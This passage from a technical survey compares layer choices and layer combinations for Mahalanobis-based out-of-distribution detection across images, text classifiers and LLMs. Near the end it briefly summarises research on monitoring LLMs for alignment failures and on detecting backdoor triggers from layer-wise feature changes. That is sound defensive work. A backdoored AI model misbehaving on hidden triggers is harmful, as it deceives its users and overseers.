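The best depth also varied between kinds of medical image in later work. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues, 2026) scored every layer of a medical vision-language model by how well the image matched written descriptions of the training data. Early layers did best for tissue slides and middle layers for brain MRI scans.

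Krumpl and colleagues compared the first block of a ResNet-18 with its penultimate layer on surgical video, using the Mahalanobis score on length-normalised features. The ID and OOD frames both showed keyhole surgery, but with different procedures and instruments. The two layers differed greatly in how well they separated the frames. Krumpl and colleagues conclude from their wider medical results that the useful signals often lie in shallow to intermediate layers. New instruments are new objects, so the rule would again have pointed to a deeper layer. However, videos from another source may also differ in camera and lighting.

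The clearest recent exception to the rule is a test of only the last layer. *MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026) applied a small vision transformer trained on general images to medical ones without further training. With length-normalised features, the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 92.6% for tissue slides from other scanners and 93.1% for children's chest X-rays when the ID data came from adults. For types of skin lesion absent from the ID data, it reached only 57.2%. By the rule, the last layer should have been worse at detecting the new scanners and better at detecting the new lesions.

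The most likely explanation for the skin result is that the last-layer features do not separate these lesions well. A poor covariance estimate is also possible, since there were only 1,535 ID images for 384 features. However, the other eight detectors in the comparison performed similarly, with AUROCs between 49% and 59%, and several of them use no covariance.

This fits the explanation behind the rule better than the rule itself. The case for deep layers depends on known classes forming tight clusters, but this transformer had never learned to distinguish skin lesions, so there was no reason to expect such clusters. It had also never learned to ignore differences between microscope scanners, so those differences could still affect its last layer.

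## Depth in vision transformers, vision-language models and text models

Most layer-by-layer tests have used convolutional networks. Two of the reasons for the working rule are weaker in transformers. Dilution gives their shallow layers no advantage, and many are trained without class labels, so their training does not force their late layers to form one tight cluster per class.

The order in which features appear does seem to carry over to vision transformers. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Ignacio Meza De la Jara and colleagues matched the layers of one vision transformer with descriptive words. Words for colours and textures matched mostly in layers 2 to 5, and words for objects and activities in layers 9 to 12.

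### Seven kinds of vision backbone

That transformer belongs to CLIP, a vision-language model that learned to match images with their captions. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and both put out vectors in a shared space. To use it as a classifier, one writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and compares the image vector I(x) with each prompt vector T_k:

p(k | x) = exp(cos(I(x), T_k)/τ) / the sum over all classes j of exp(cos(I(x), T_j)/τ),

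where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and τ is a constant. Maximum concept matching (MCM) takes the largest of these probabilities as the measure of familiarity.

Meza De la Jara and colleagues compared CLIP with six other kinds of vision backbone: SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, which also learned from images and text; DINOv2, MoCo v3 and MAE, which learned from images without labels; and a supervised vision transformer. The ID images came from ImageNet-1K, and the OOD images showed plants and animals, scenes and textures. The researchers scored intermediate layers by passing their features through the network's own final head and computing either MCM or the maximum softmax probability.

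Most of the networks did best at or near the final layer and generally did worst at early layers, with a few exceptions, such as a lower FPR95 at layer 3 of DINOv2. However, the final head was trained only on the final layer's output, so an early layer may contain a signal that the head can't extract. The Mahalanobis score doesn't have this limitation, because it estimates new means and a new covariance at every layer. These results are therefore weak evidence against using the Mahalanobis score at early layers.

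Averaging the scores of several layers, always including the last, helped more than switching to a different single layer. The best combinations had three to six layers. Detection improved most consistently with the smaller CLIP models and moderately with MoCo v3 and MAE, but barely changed with supervised transformers. With the larger CLIP ViT-L/14 and Perception Encoder, combining many layers made detection worse.

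Two measurements suggest why CLIP benefits more than supervised transformers. Features differ more between CLIP's layers, yet many of the layers predict the same class for the same image, so their scores are varied but compatible. In supervised transformers, features change less from layer to layer. The early layers also give nearly equal probabilities to all classes when read through the final head, so they add little to the average.

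SVCCA, the measure of similarity between layers, mainly compares the directions with the most variance. The Mahalanobis distance gives the most weight to the directions with the least variance, so two layers that look redundant under SVCCA could still give different Mahalanobis scores.

### Choosing layers by entropy

Trying every combination on OOD images would require knowing the shift in advance. Meza De la Jara and colleagues instead choose a combination from unlabelled ID images:

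1. Compute the MCM score of every ID image at every layer.
2. List the candidate combinations, each with the final layer and at most four others. With 12 layers there are 562 of them.
3. For each combination, average each image's scores over the chosen layers.
4. Sort these averages into B bins and record the share p_b of images in each bin.
5. Compute the entropy H = −(the sum over all bins of p_b log p_b) and keep the combination with the lowest value.

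Entropy is low when most images fall into a few bins. With four bins, a combination that puts 94% of the images in one bin and 2% in each of the others has an entropy of 0.29, using natural logarithms. One that spreads the images evenly has an entropy of 1.39, so the rule ranks the first higher.

The reasoning is that tightly grouped ID scores leave more room for OOD scores to fall outside the group. OOD scores may still fall inside it, because the rule uses no OOD images. For example, if a layer gave every image the same score, averaging that score with the final layer's would halve the spread of the scores. This would usually lower the entropy if the bins have a fixed width, but the ranking of the images, and therefore the AUROC, would stay the same. The case for the rule is thus mainly empirical. In two CLIP models, combinations with lower entropy tended to have a lower FPR95 on the four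 OOD datasets.

For CLIP ViT-B/16, the rule lowered average FPR95 from 42.3% to 30.7% compared with the final layer alone. FPR95 fell from 57.3% to 25.5% on Textures but rose from 37.4% to 45.6% on SUN, a dataset of scenes. For ViT-L/14, the average barely changed (37.2% to 37.1%). The rule also raised AUROC on two datasets of new classes that resemble the known ones, from 73.5% to 81.0% on NINCO and from 62.7% to 70.4% on SSB-hard. Intermediate layers can therefore help detect new classes as well as changes in appearance, at least when used alongside the final layer.

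The best layers also depend on the ID data. Meza De la Jara and colleagues ranked all the combinations by FPR95, once with ImageNet-1K as the ID dataset and once with Pascal-VOC, a smaller collection of object photographs. Only four were among the best 50 for both datasets.

### Medical images and the number of bins

Rai and colleagues applied the same ideas to two medical versions of CLIP. With UniMedCLIP, detection performance peaked in the early layers for tissue slides and in the middle layers for brain MRI scans. They attribute this difference to the images, since a tissue slide is mostly fine texture, whereas a brain scan has a fixed anatomical structure.

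The layer-by-layer results average over near-OOD and far-OOD data, so the contrast is between types of image more than kinds of shift. For the tissue slides, the near-OOD images came from other cancers, species and scanners, and the far-OOD images showed cells prepared in other ways. For the MRI scans, the near-OOD images were CT scans of the brain. Replacing MRI with CT changes how the images look, so under the rule, shallow layers should work best, but the average doesn't show which layer was best for the CT scans alone.

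Rai and colleagues also found that the entropy rule can depend heavily on the number of bins. They tried 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 bins on the brain scans, with fewer than 1,000 ID images. The AUROC for the CT scans varied by up to 19.3 points because changing the bin count changed which layer the rule selected. Meza De la Jara and colleagues had found stable results between 16 and 128 bins and worse results outside that range.

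A small sample makes the entropy estimate noisier. With 900 images and 64 bins, each bin holds 14 images on average, so the choice between combinations with similar entropies can depend on chance. But sample size may not be the whole explanation, because the Pascal-VOC test set had only 906 images and its results were stable over the same range. Two of the five bin counts that Rai and colleagues tried, 4 and 8, lie below that range.

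To fix this, they compute the entropy with all five bin counts and average the results before choosing a combination. The table gives AUROCs in percent for the final layer alone, the original rule with 16 bins, and the averaged version.

| Model | ID images | OOD group | Final layer | 16 bins | Five bin counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniMedCLIP | Tissue slides | Near | 50.5 | 29.1 | 54.6 |
| UniMedCLIP | Tissue slides | Far | 84.3 | 97.1 | 97.4 |
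| UniMedCLIP | Brain MRI | Near | 55.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| UniMedCLIP | Brain MRI | Far | 8.6 | 97.7 | 99.2 |
| BioMedCLIP | Tissue slides | Near | 52.7 | 32.1 | 36.4 |
| BioMedCLIP | Tissue slides | Far | 46.3 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| BioMedCLIP | Brain MRI | Near | 90.4 | 50.0 | 97.3 |
| BioMedCLIP | Brain MRI | Far | 49.0 | 60.7 | 100.0 |

Averaging over bin counts helped most on brain scans with BioMedCLIP. But on the near-OOD tissue slides, the chosen layers often did worse than chance, so slides from other cancers, species or scanners tended to score as more familiar than the ID slides. A rule that uses only ID images can't detect this reversal.

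Both sets of experiments measure similarity between images and text, so they give evidence about where in a network the signal lies, but only indirect evidence about the Mahalanobis distance. The projection into the shared space may remove a direction in which an unfamiliar image stands out. MCM would then miss the image, but a Mahalanobis score computed before the projection could still detect it.

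*VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses the Mahalanobis distance directly in a multimodal transformer that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. It fits a separate mean and covariance to the last-layer features at each token position, then takes the largest distance over all positions. Scoring the tokens separately worked better in its tests, probably because averaging can hide a single unusual token. It bases its choice of the last layer on earlier work.

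### The same detectors on a transformer and a ResNet-50

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* applies the same detectors to a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, both trained on ImageNet-1K, which allows a more direct comparison of architectures. Its own detector, SAID, uses autoencoders at four depths of each network (layers 4, 7, 10 and 13 of the transformer) and averages the four similarity scores. The table gives AUROCs in percent. The two Mahalanobis columns use only penultimate-layer features.

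| OOD images | ViT-B/16, plain Mahalanobis | ViT-B/16, relative Mahalanobis | ViT-B/16, SAID | ResNet-50, SAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 71.3 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 64.3 |
| NINCO | 86.4 | 87.2 | 87.3 | 78.4 |
| Textures | 89.3 | 89.3 | 95.3 | 97.6 |
| Handwritten digits | 93.8 | 91.4 | 98.6 | 99.8 |
| Average of eight sets | 89.4 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 89.6 |

The plain Mahalanobis score works far better on the transformer than on the ResNet-50. Its AUROC is 71.3% on SSB-hard, compared with 46.9% on the ResNet-50, and its average over all eight sets is 89.4%, compared with 74.0%. The relative distance greatly improved detection of new classes on the ResNet-50 but makes little difference on the transformer. Dilution may explain part of this, because a ViT-B/16 has 768 penultimate features and a ResNet-50 has 2,048. The last layer of a supervised transformer is therefore a good choice for detecting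 similar new classes, even with the plain score.

SAID's advantage over the Mahalanobis scores comes almost entirely from images that look very different from ImageNet. On the transformer, it beats the plain score by about five points on digits and six on Textures, but by only about one on SSB-hard and NINCO. On the ResNet-50, it does worse than the relative distance on SSB-hard and NINCO. This is roughly what we would expect if intermediate layers mainly add information about appearance, though SAID also measures similarity differently from the Mahalanobis scores.

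A comparison within SAID isolates the effect of depth better. Using all four depths of the transformer instead of only the last raised the AUROC on every dataset, both for new classes and for changes in appearance. The changes in appearance included corrupted photographs, artistic renditions, and photographs taken under other lighting and camera settings. In a two-dimensional map of the features, the corrupted photographs largely overlapped with ordinary ones at the final layer, while at layers 4 and 7 they were more clearly separate and formed groups by type of corruption. Such maps can distort distances, but the pattern matches the fading that the rule predicts.

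Intermediate layers also improved a nearest-neighbour distance, but they did not improve the relative Mahalanobis distance and sometimes made it worse. If all classes had the same mean at an early layer, the two terms of the relative distance would cancel, and it would be zero for every image. The relative distance can therefore remove the signal that makes early layers useful. Krumpl and colleagues' method, PRISM, combines the features of several layers before computing any distance. They also test it on the transformers ViT and Swin.

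### Layer-wise scores in text classifiers

A text model such as BERT computes a vector for each token at every layer. Combining these into one vector per layer allows the Mahalanobis score to be computed at every layer. Darrin, Staerman and colleagues (2024) did this for six BERT-family models in *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*. They fine-tuned the models on classification tasks with up to 150 classes and tested them on about 180 pairs of ID and OOD datasets in four languages.

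The best layer varied with the OOD dataset, and the last layer was rarely the best. Darrin and colleagues therefore look at the whole sequence of scores across the layers, using only training data. Each class has its own mean and covariance at each layer, so a text in a model with L layers and C classes has L × C distances. The procedure has four steps:

1. For every training text, record its distances to its own class at all L layers.
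2. For each class, fit an anomaly detector to these lists of L distances.
3. For a new text, compute the corresponding list for every class and let that class's detector rate how unusual it is.
4. Take the lowest of the C ratings, and flag the text if even this one is high.

One of the anomaly detectors they tried is an isolation forest. It repeatedly picks a layer at random and splits the training lists at a random value between the smallest and largest distance at that layer. An unusual list ends up alone after a few splits. Multiplying all the distances at one layer by a constant doesn't change the result, so a layer can't dominate just because its distances are large.

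The table gives average AUROCs in percent for the Mahalanobis distance and for cosine similarity to the closest training text. The oracle uses the OOD texts to select the best layer for each OOD dataset.

| Layers used | Mahalanobis | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 92 | 92 |
| Mean over all layers | 74 | 93 |
| Isolation forest over all layers | 94 | 94 |
| Best single layer (oracle) | 95 | 97 |

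With the Mahalanobis distance, the oracle beat the last layer by only three points on average, compared with 17 to 21 points for the chest X-rays in the previous section. The last layer is therefore a much safer default for fine-tuned text classifiers, though it is seldom the best. Individual pairs can differ considerably from the average, since the AUROCs had a standard deviation of about ten points.

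Averaging the raw distances made detection much worse. Taking the median over the layers, which limits the influence of any one layer, was hardly better (75%), so a single layer with very large distances is probably not the main cause. Cosine similarities have the same range at every layer, and averaging them did not make detection worse. Cosine similarity reached 99% when the layers were combined in another way. This is higher than its oracle, so the pattern of scores across layers can contain more information than any single layer.

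Darrin and colleagues also examined which layers the isolation forest relied on in a BERT model trained to recognise emotions. The most useful layers were different for newsgroup posts and for sentence pairs used to test logical inference, and the last layer was not the most useful for either. But two datasets usually differ in topic, style and classes at once, so these results don't show whether changes in style are easier to detect in shallow layers and new classes are easier to detect in deep ones.

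### Large language models

A large language model is trained mainly to predict the next token, which does not require its last layer to separate the categories that a particular application needs. Fine-tuning can change this. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tests Mahalanobis detectors on both the original Gemma 2 9B and a guard model, a version fine-tuned to classify text as safe or unsafe. The best results came from the last token in the last layers of the guard model. The paper's explanation is that the guard model's classifier uses this token as its input, so training arranges the token's features around the boundary between safe and unsafe text. This agrees with the argument for using deep layers in image classifiers.

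Elsewhere the useful depth varies between model families. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. It measures how much the last token's features change from one layer to the next, δ_ℓ = h_(ℓ+1) − h_ℓ, and scores each change by

s_ℓ = |(δ_ℓ − μ_ℓ) / σ_ℓ|,

where μ_ℓ and σ_ℓ hold the usual mean and standard deviation of each entry. This is an (unsquared) Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between features. The signal was strongest in the middle layers of Llama-3, in middle to late layers of Qwen and in late layers of Gemma-2, so the method monitors every layer.

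Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, distinguished changes of topic and style from new classes within a familiar style. They used the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2 and represented each layer by its ten most active sparse features. Pairs of texts from the same domain shared relatively few of these features in early layers and more in the middle layers, while late layers became more specific to each text. The last layers of a supervised image classifier, by contrast, tend to pull images of the same class together.

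These overlaps show at which layers texts from one domain resemble each other, but a layer could make all texts look alike, including OOD ones, so Shaheen and Mendelson also measured detection directly. Checking whether a text's features had appeared at the same layer in the ID data gave an average AUROC of 84.5%. Checking pairs of features from neighbouring layers raised it to 91.6%, and using three layers gave no further gain.

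The full detector learns how likely each feature is to follow another in the next layer, and averages over all the layers. In one group of tests, the ID texts were newsgroup posts and the OOD texts came from other datasets, such as film reviews, so both topic and style changed. In the other group, the OOD texts came from the same dataset as the ID texts but belonged to different classes, and they were much harder to detect. For some datasets, including news topics, the detector was still competitive with a strong method that compares the likelihoods from two language models.

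The detector did badly with the smaller model on CLINC150, a collection of short requests with 150 intents, such as different banking queries. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute this to features that are too coarse, so that requests with different intents activate overlapping features at every depth. If so, choosing a deeper layer of the same model would not help, just as the last layer of a general vision transformer failed to separate skin lesions that it had never learned to distinguish. The comparison shows that new intents are harder to detect than new topics, but not which layer would be best for either, because the detector averages over all the layers and doesn't use a Mahalanobis distance.

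## Large benchmarks that compare one deep layer with many layers

Large benchmarks cover far more OOD datasets than most layer-by-layer tests, but they rarely report results for single layers. They do include two versions of the Mahalanobis score, MDS, which uses only the penultimate features, and MDSEns, which adds up weighted scores from several layers. Comparing the two gives a rough test of whether earlier layers help, and the result depends on the kind of image. On ImageNet, MDSEns does no better than guessing at detecting new classes similar to the training classes, but on medical images it ranks first of 24 detectors.

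### How MDSEns gets its weights

MDSEns computes the Mahalanobis score S_ℓ(x) at each of L layers and combines the results as

T(x) = w_1 S_1(x) + … + w_L S_L(x).

Logistic regression sets the weights from a calibration set of ID and OOD images. It models the probability that an image is OOD as 1/(1 + exp(−b − T(x))) and picks the weights and the constant b that make the calibration labels most probable. The method also changes each image's pixels slightly before scoring it.

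MDSEns sets its layer weights using labelled OOD images, which MDS never uses, so it has an advantage besides its extra layers. It could nearly reproduce MDS by giving every layer except the last a weight of zero, so it should rarely do much worse than MDS if the calibration images resemble the test images. If MDSEns does better than MDS on OOD data unlike its calibration images, the earlier layers probably contain a useful signal. If it does worse, either the weights did not carry over to the new data or the code has a bug, and the earlier layers may still contain a useful signal.

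### Natural images in OpenOOD v1.5

Zhang and colleagues tested both scores on four training sets. They used a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K and a ResNet-18 for the other three, including ImageNet-200, which contains 200 of the ImageNet-1K classes. The table gives AUROCs in percent.

| Training set | MDS, near-OOD | MDSEns, near-OOD | MDS, far-OOD | MDSEns, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.2 | 60.4 | 89.7 | 73.9 |
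| CIFAR-100 | 58.7 | 46.3 | 69.4 | 66.0 |
| ImageNet-200 | 61.9 | 54.3 | 74.7 | 69.3 |
| ImageNet-1K | 55.4 | 49.7 | 74.3 | 67.5 |

MDSEns did worse in all eight comparisons. The working rule may explain the near-OOD results. Zhang and colleagues included in each near-OOD group a dataset from the same source as the training images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for example, both come from a larger collection called Tiny Images, so they look similar and give shallow layers little to detect. The benchmark also leaves out the badly resized LSUN and Tiny ImageNet files, on which MDSEns had done so well in 2018.

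The rule does not explain the far-OOD results. Handwritten digits and close-ups of textures look nothing like CIFAR-10 photographs, yet MDSEns trailed MDS by 16 points on that group. The calibration data may be partly responsible. It included 1,000 OOD photographs from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes for the CIFAR networks, and 1,763 from OpenImage-O for the ImageNet networks. Weights fitted to such photographs may not suit white digits on a black background. Zhang and colleagues also kept the classes of the OOD calibration images out of the test sets to avoid overoptimistic results.

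### A rerun with different results

Krumpl and colleagues evaluated both scores again on the CIFAR test sets, using ResNet-18 networks that OpenOOD released. The AUROCs below are averages of their results over the same near-OOD and far-OOD datasets as before.

| Training set | OOD group | MDS | MDSEns |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 84.2 | 85.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 89.8 | 90.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 58.8 | 61.4 |
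| CIFAR-100 | Far | 69.5 | 81.2 |

The MDS figures match the earlier ones to within 0.1 points, but the MDSEns figures are 15 to 25 points higher, and MDSEns now beats MDS in every row. The difference probably comes from the code or settings for MDSEns, because different networks or test images would have affected MDS too. In February 2024 a user of OpenOOD's public code opened an issue questioning the number of layers assigned in MDSEns, though this doesn't show that the code was wrong. Still, the original CIFAR results are poor evidence against earlier layers.

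In the rerun, the gains also fit the working rule more closely. With the CIFAR-100 network, MDSEns raised the AUROC from 68.0% to 88.6% on handwritten digits and from 70.6% to 83.4% on house numbers. The gains were smaller on photographs of scenes (63.2% to 67.0%) and CIFAR-10 images (56.0% to 57.2%).

On ImageNet-1K, MDSEns also performed poorly in the rerun. Krumpl and colleagues report overall AUROCs of 89.8% for MDS and 54.4% for MDSEns with a ResNet-50, but these averages include an extra group containing digits and pictures of clothing, so they are not comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues. On individual datasets, MDSEns reached 43.2% on SSB-hard and 51.5% on NINCO, compared with 70.4% and 82.6% for MDS. It scored lower than MDS on all seven OOD datasets, both with the ResNet-50 and with two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T.

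This ResNet-50 had different trained weights from the one in OpenOOD v1.5. Its MDS score averaged 76.5% across SSB-hard and NINCO, compared with 55.4% for the earlier network. Two networks with the same architecture can therefore differ by 21 points at the same layer, as large a difference as the choice of layer made in the chest X-ray experiments.

The strangest result is for handwritten digits, which MDS separated from ImageNet photographs almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.8%, while MDSEns reached only 54.7%. The weighted sum must have hidden a signal that was clear in the last layer.

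Negative weights could have this effect. Logistic regression may subtract one layer's score from another's if doing so cancels variation the two layers share. Suppose it gives the deep score a weight of 1 and the shallow score a weight of −0.5. An ordinary image that scores 100 at both layers gets a total of 50. An input that scores 150 at the deep layer and 400 at the shallow one is unusual at both, but its total is −50, so it appears more familiar than the ordinary image.

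### Medical images in OpenMIBOOD

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 detectors on three medical tasks. In MIDOG, a ResNet-50 classifies small crops of stained tissue as showing a dividing cell, a lookalike or neither. In PhaKIR, a ResNet-18 identifies the surgical instrument in a video frame of a gallbladder operation. In OASIS-3, a three-dimensional network distinguishes MRI scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of people with normal cognition.

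Besides near-OOD and far-OOD data, each task has a group that Gutbrod and colleagues call covariate-shifted ID. These images have the same labels as the training data but, for example, come from another scanner or contain smoke. The table gives AUROCs in percent.

| Task | OOD group | MDS | MDSEns |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIDOG | Covariate-shifted ID | 58.6 | 99.2 |
| MIDOG | Near | 63.2 | 91.8 |
| MIDOG | Far | 90.9 | 100.0 |
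| PhaKIR | Covariate-shifted ID | 56.0 | 65.1 |
| PhaKIR | Near | 76.5 | 97.1 |
| PhaKIR | Far | 51.5 | 98.5 |
| OASIS-3 | Covariate-shifted ID | 96.3 | 100.0 |
| OASIS-3 | Near | 96.2 | 99.5 |
| OASIS-3 | Far | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Averaged over the three near-OOD groups, MDSEns reached 96.1%. The second-best detector, which combines penultimate features with the class outputs, reached 80.7%, and MDS came fourth with 78.6%. Krumpl and colleagues obtained near-OOD results for MDSEns within 1.3 points of these on all three tasks, so differences in code matter much less here.

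However, the calibration data gave MDSEns a large advantage. Gutbrod and colleagues set aside some images from every near-OOD dataset for calibration, and tested on images from different slides or videos in the same datasets. MDSEns could therefore learn which layers detect the particular shifts in the test. The rules of OpenOOD v1.5 make this much harder.

This cannot explain the whole gain, because the calibration set contained no far-OOD or covariate-shifted images. On the far-OOD data for PhaKIR, which show eye operations and the inside of the bowel, MDSEns led by 47 points. Layers before the last evidently held a strong signal for those images.

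Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that feature-based detectors do well on medical images because these images vary less. The standard deviation of pixel intensity is about 0.15 for the MIDOG and PhaKIR training data and 0.23 for ImageNet-1K. If every training image shows similarly stained tissue from one scanner, a slight colour change can lie far outside the usual range at a shallow layer. The same change would be much less unusual among ImageNet photographs, which already vary widely in colour and lighting.

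The brain scan results do not fit a simple contrast between shallow and deep layers. MDS detected scans from an unfamiliar MRI scanner with an AUROC of 92.6% but almost entirely missed a change of scanner in tissue slides. That MRI scanner was the only one of eight that stored images in a different orientation. Gutbrod and colleagues corrected the orientation, but the scans may have differed in other ways.

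### New cell types with and without a new scanner

The MIDOG images help to explain why MDSEns did so well, because they are grouped into numbered domains with known differences. The network was trained on domain 1a, whose images come from one scanner at one institute. Domains 1b and 1c differ from 1a mainly in the scanner. Domains 5 and 7 contain other cell types but share 1a's scanner, institute and staining procedure. The remaining domains combine new cell types with changes in how the images were made, and the cells in domain 6a also come from another species. The table gives AUROCs in percent.

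| Domain | Main difference from the training data | MDS | MDSEns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1b | Scanner | 56.9 | 98.6 |
| 1c | Scanner | 60.3 | 99.8 |
| 5 | Cell type | 63.7 | 71.5 |
| 7 | Cell type | 52.5 | 73.8 |
| 6a | Cell type, species, scanner and institute | 62.6 | 99.0 |
| 2, 3, 4 and 6b (average) | Cell type and image production | 65.9 | 99.7 |

MDSEns almost perfectly detected every domain where the images were produced differently, but it was much weaker when only the cell type changed. Its FPR95 was 84.1% on domain 5 and 2.0% on domain 6a. MDS scored about the same on both domains, so adding a new scanner, institute and species made no visible difference at the penultimate layer.

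Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that much of MDSEns's success comes from covariate shift, which appears in early layers as changes in edges, shapes and colours. They therefore mark its results as "potentially misleading". Five of the seven near-OOD domains in MIDOG involve a change in image production, so the 91.8% average mostly reflects how well MDSEns detects such changes. A hospital that always used the same scanner could expect results closer to the roughly 72% that MDSEns scored on domains 5 and 7.

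The two scanner-only domains are among the best evidence for the first half of the working rule. The label set and cell type stay the same, and the extra layers raise the AUROC by about 40 points. But the calibration images included other scanner changes, so the result does not show that one could have found the right weights without such examples.

Domains 5 and 7 fit the second half of the rule less well. MDSEns beat MDS by 8 points on domain 5 and by 21 on domain 7, but adding earlier layers should hardly have helped if new cell types were mainly visible in deep features. Part of this gain may come from calibration, which included slides from both domains. The exact size of the gain is also uncertain because the ID test set has only 251 crops from five slides.

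The new cell types are formally a covariate shift, like the pacemaker in the chest X-rays, because the three possible labels are the same in every domain. Gutbrod and colleagues nevertheless describe them as a semantic shift. The task did not require the network to group cells by tumour type in its late layers. If different tumours also differ in texture or colour, earlier layers may well represent them better. These domains show that a biologically new kind of cell can be hard to detect at any depth, but they do not directly test how to detect new classes.

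### Smoke in surgical video

MDSEns still had difficulty with one change of appearance, the smoke produced by sealing tissue with heat. Gutbrod and colleagues sorted the smoky PhaKIR frames into medium smoke, where the instrument is still clearly visible, and heavy smoke, where it is not. MDSEns reached an AUROC of 45.7% for medium smoke and 84.4% for heavy smoke, which average to the 65.1% in the earlier table. MDS reached 38.3% and 73.8%.

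Gutbrod and colleagues attribute the poor result for medium smoke to the network's task, which is to recognise instruments. The smoke is often faint and confined to parts of the frame without an instrument. The network probably makes little use of those parts, so its features barely encode the smoke. In an example frame, a map of the regions that influenced the prediction highlighted the instrument rather than the smoke. Gutbrod and colleagues expect that smoke would affect the features more if the network classified organs instead.

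This explanation fits late layers better than early ones. A convolution applies the same filters at every position, so smoke in a corner of the frame changes the shallow activations there whatever the task. However, averaging over the frame can dilute a local change. Smoke also softens edges, which may make a frame look more ordinary, as blur can. The calibration data contained new instruments and operations but no smoky frames, so the weights may not have favoured the layers that respond to smoke.

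The choice of videos may also matter. The clear test frames all come from one operation that was not in the training data. The smoky test frames come from five operations, four of which also supplied training frames. A smoky frame may therefore share its patient and lighting with the training data, which would make smoky frames look more familiar than clear ones and could push AUROCs below 50%. On medium smoke, 21 of the 24 detectors scored below 50%.

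Smoke is thus an exception to the claim that adding shallow layers makes changes of appearance easy to detect, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of smoke. One could isolate it by adding artificial smoke to the clear test frames, as Anthony and Kamnitsas added squares to chest X-rays.

### Industrial images

*ICONIC-444* (2026) presents a dataset of 3.1 million images from a controlled industrial environment, where new objects can be introduced without changing the camera. Krumpl and colleagues used its four classification tasks, which involve almonds, wheat, kernels and food-grade products. The near-OOD images show other foods from the same dataset, and the far-OOD images show objects that are not food. A third group contains ordinary photographs from ImageNet and similar collections. The table gives AUROCs in percent, averaged over the four tasks. CCT is a compact transformer,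 and ConvNeXt-S is a recent convolutional network.

| Network | OOD images | MDS | MDSEns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Other foods | 89.1 | 87.9 |
| ResNet-18 | Objects other than food | 97.0 | 97.2 |
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary photographs | 99.8 | 96.3 |
| CCT | Other foods | 74.2 | 59.0 |
| CCT | Objects other than food | 78.4 | 72.1 |
| CCT | Ordinary photographs | 84.4 | 31.6 |
| ConvNeXt-S | Other foods | 90.4 | 92.4 |
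| ConvNeXt-S | Objects other than food | 95.9 | 97.7 |
| ConvNeXt-S | Ordinary photographs | 98.9 | 74.8 |

With the ResNet-18, MDS averaged 95.3% over the three groups and MDSEns averaged 93.8%. For new objects from the same dataset, the two scores differed by about one point at most. The last layer was therefore enough for this network, which fits the rule for cases where the camera and lighting stay the same. But with ConvNeXt-S, the extra layers raised the score by about two points.

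For CCT and ConvNeXt-S, the largest losses came from ordinary photographs, which differ most from the training images and should be the easiest to reject. With ConvNeXt-S, MDSEns had an AUROC of 75.0% and an FPR95 of 25.0% on three of the four photograph collections. MDSEns would get exactly these averages if it separated the images perfectly in three tasks and ranked them in exactly the reverse order in the fourth. Negative weights could cause such a reversal, because a very unusual image can have an extremely large score at a layer with a negative weight. Krumpl and colleagues do not report the weights for this case, so this explanation is a guess.

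### Do the fitted weights transfer?

Krumpl and colleagues tested how much the calibration data matter. They took each set of block weights mentioned in the first section, which was fitted on a single OOD dataset, applied it to all the OOD datasets for the same task (MIDOG, PhaKIR or ImageNet-1K), and recorded the average FPR95.

The weights changed with the calibration set, favouring shallow blocks for some tissue slides and deeper ones for ImageNet. Krumpl and colleagues conclude that fitted weights can help when the calibration images represent the shifts that will occur in use, but may not work for other shifts.

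A small calculation shows how much can go wrong. Suppose a shallow and a deep layer give scores that vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1 for both ID and OOD images. A new scanner raises the average shallow score by 3 and the average deep score by 0.3. A new cell type leaves the shallow score unchanged and raises the deep one by 1.5. If the scores are Gaussian, logistic regression gives each layer a weight proportional to the average increase in its score. With weights w and increases d, the AUROC is

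AUROC = Φ( w·d / (√2 |w|) ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, as before.

Calibrating on the new scanner gives the shallow layer ten times the weight of the deep one. The detector detects the new scanner with an AUROC of about 98% but the new cell type with only 54%, although the deep layer alone would reach 86%. Calibrating the same two layers on the new cell type instead gives all the weight to the deep layer, and the AUROC for the new scanner falls from 98% to 58%.

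The fitted weights are also an imperfect guide to which layer is best. Two layers with similar scores can share the weight between them, or one can receive a negative weight that cancels noise in the other. The weights can also depend on the scale of each layer's scores. If they apply to raw scores and the features are Gaussian, the first block of a ResNet-50 needs nearly three times the weight of the much wider last block to have the same influence. This could exaggerate the preference for shallow blocks in MIDOG. But scale alone cannot explain why the favoured depth changed, because the ImageNet network is also a ResNet-50 with the same channel counts, and its deeper blocks got more weight.

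## Combining depths when no outlier examples are available

MDSEns needs OOD examples to set its layer weights, and weights fitted to one shift can fail on another. Someone who can't predict the shift needs an ID-only method, one whose settings all come from ID data. FRODO's plain average over layers and the entropy rule for choosing layers, both mentioned above, are ID-only. The other options are to use artificial outliers to pick one layer, run several detectors side by side, convert the scores to a common scale before combining them, or join the features of all layers before computing any distance.

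### Picking one block with shuffled images

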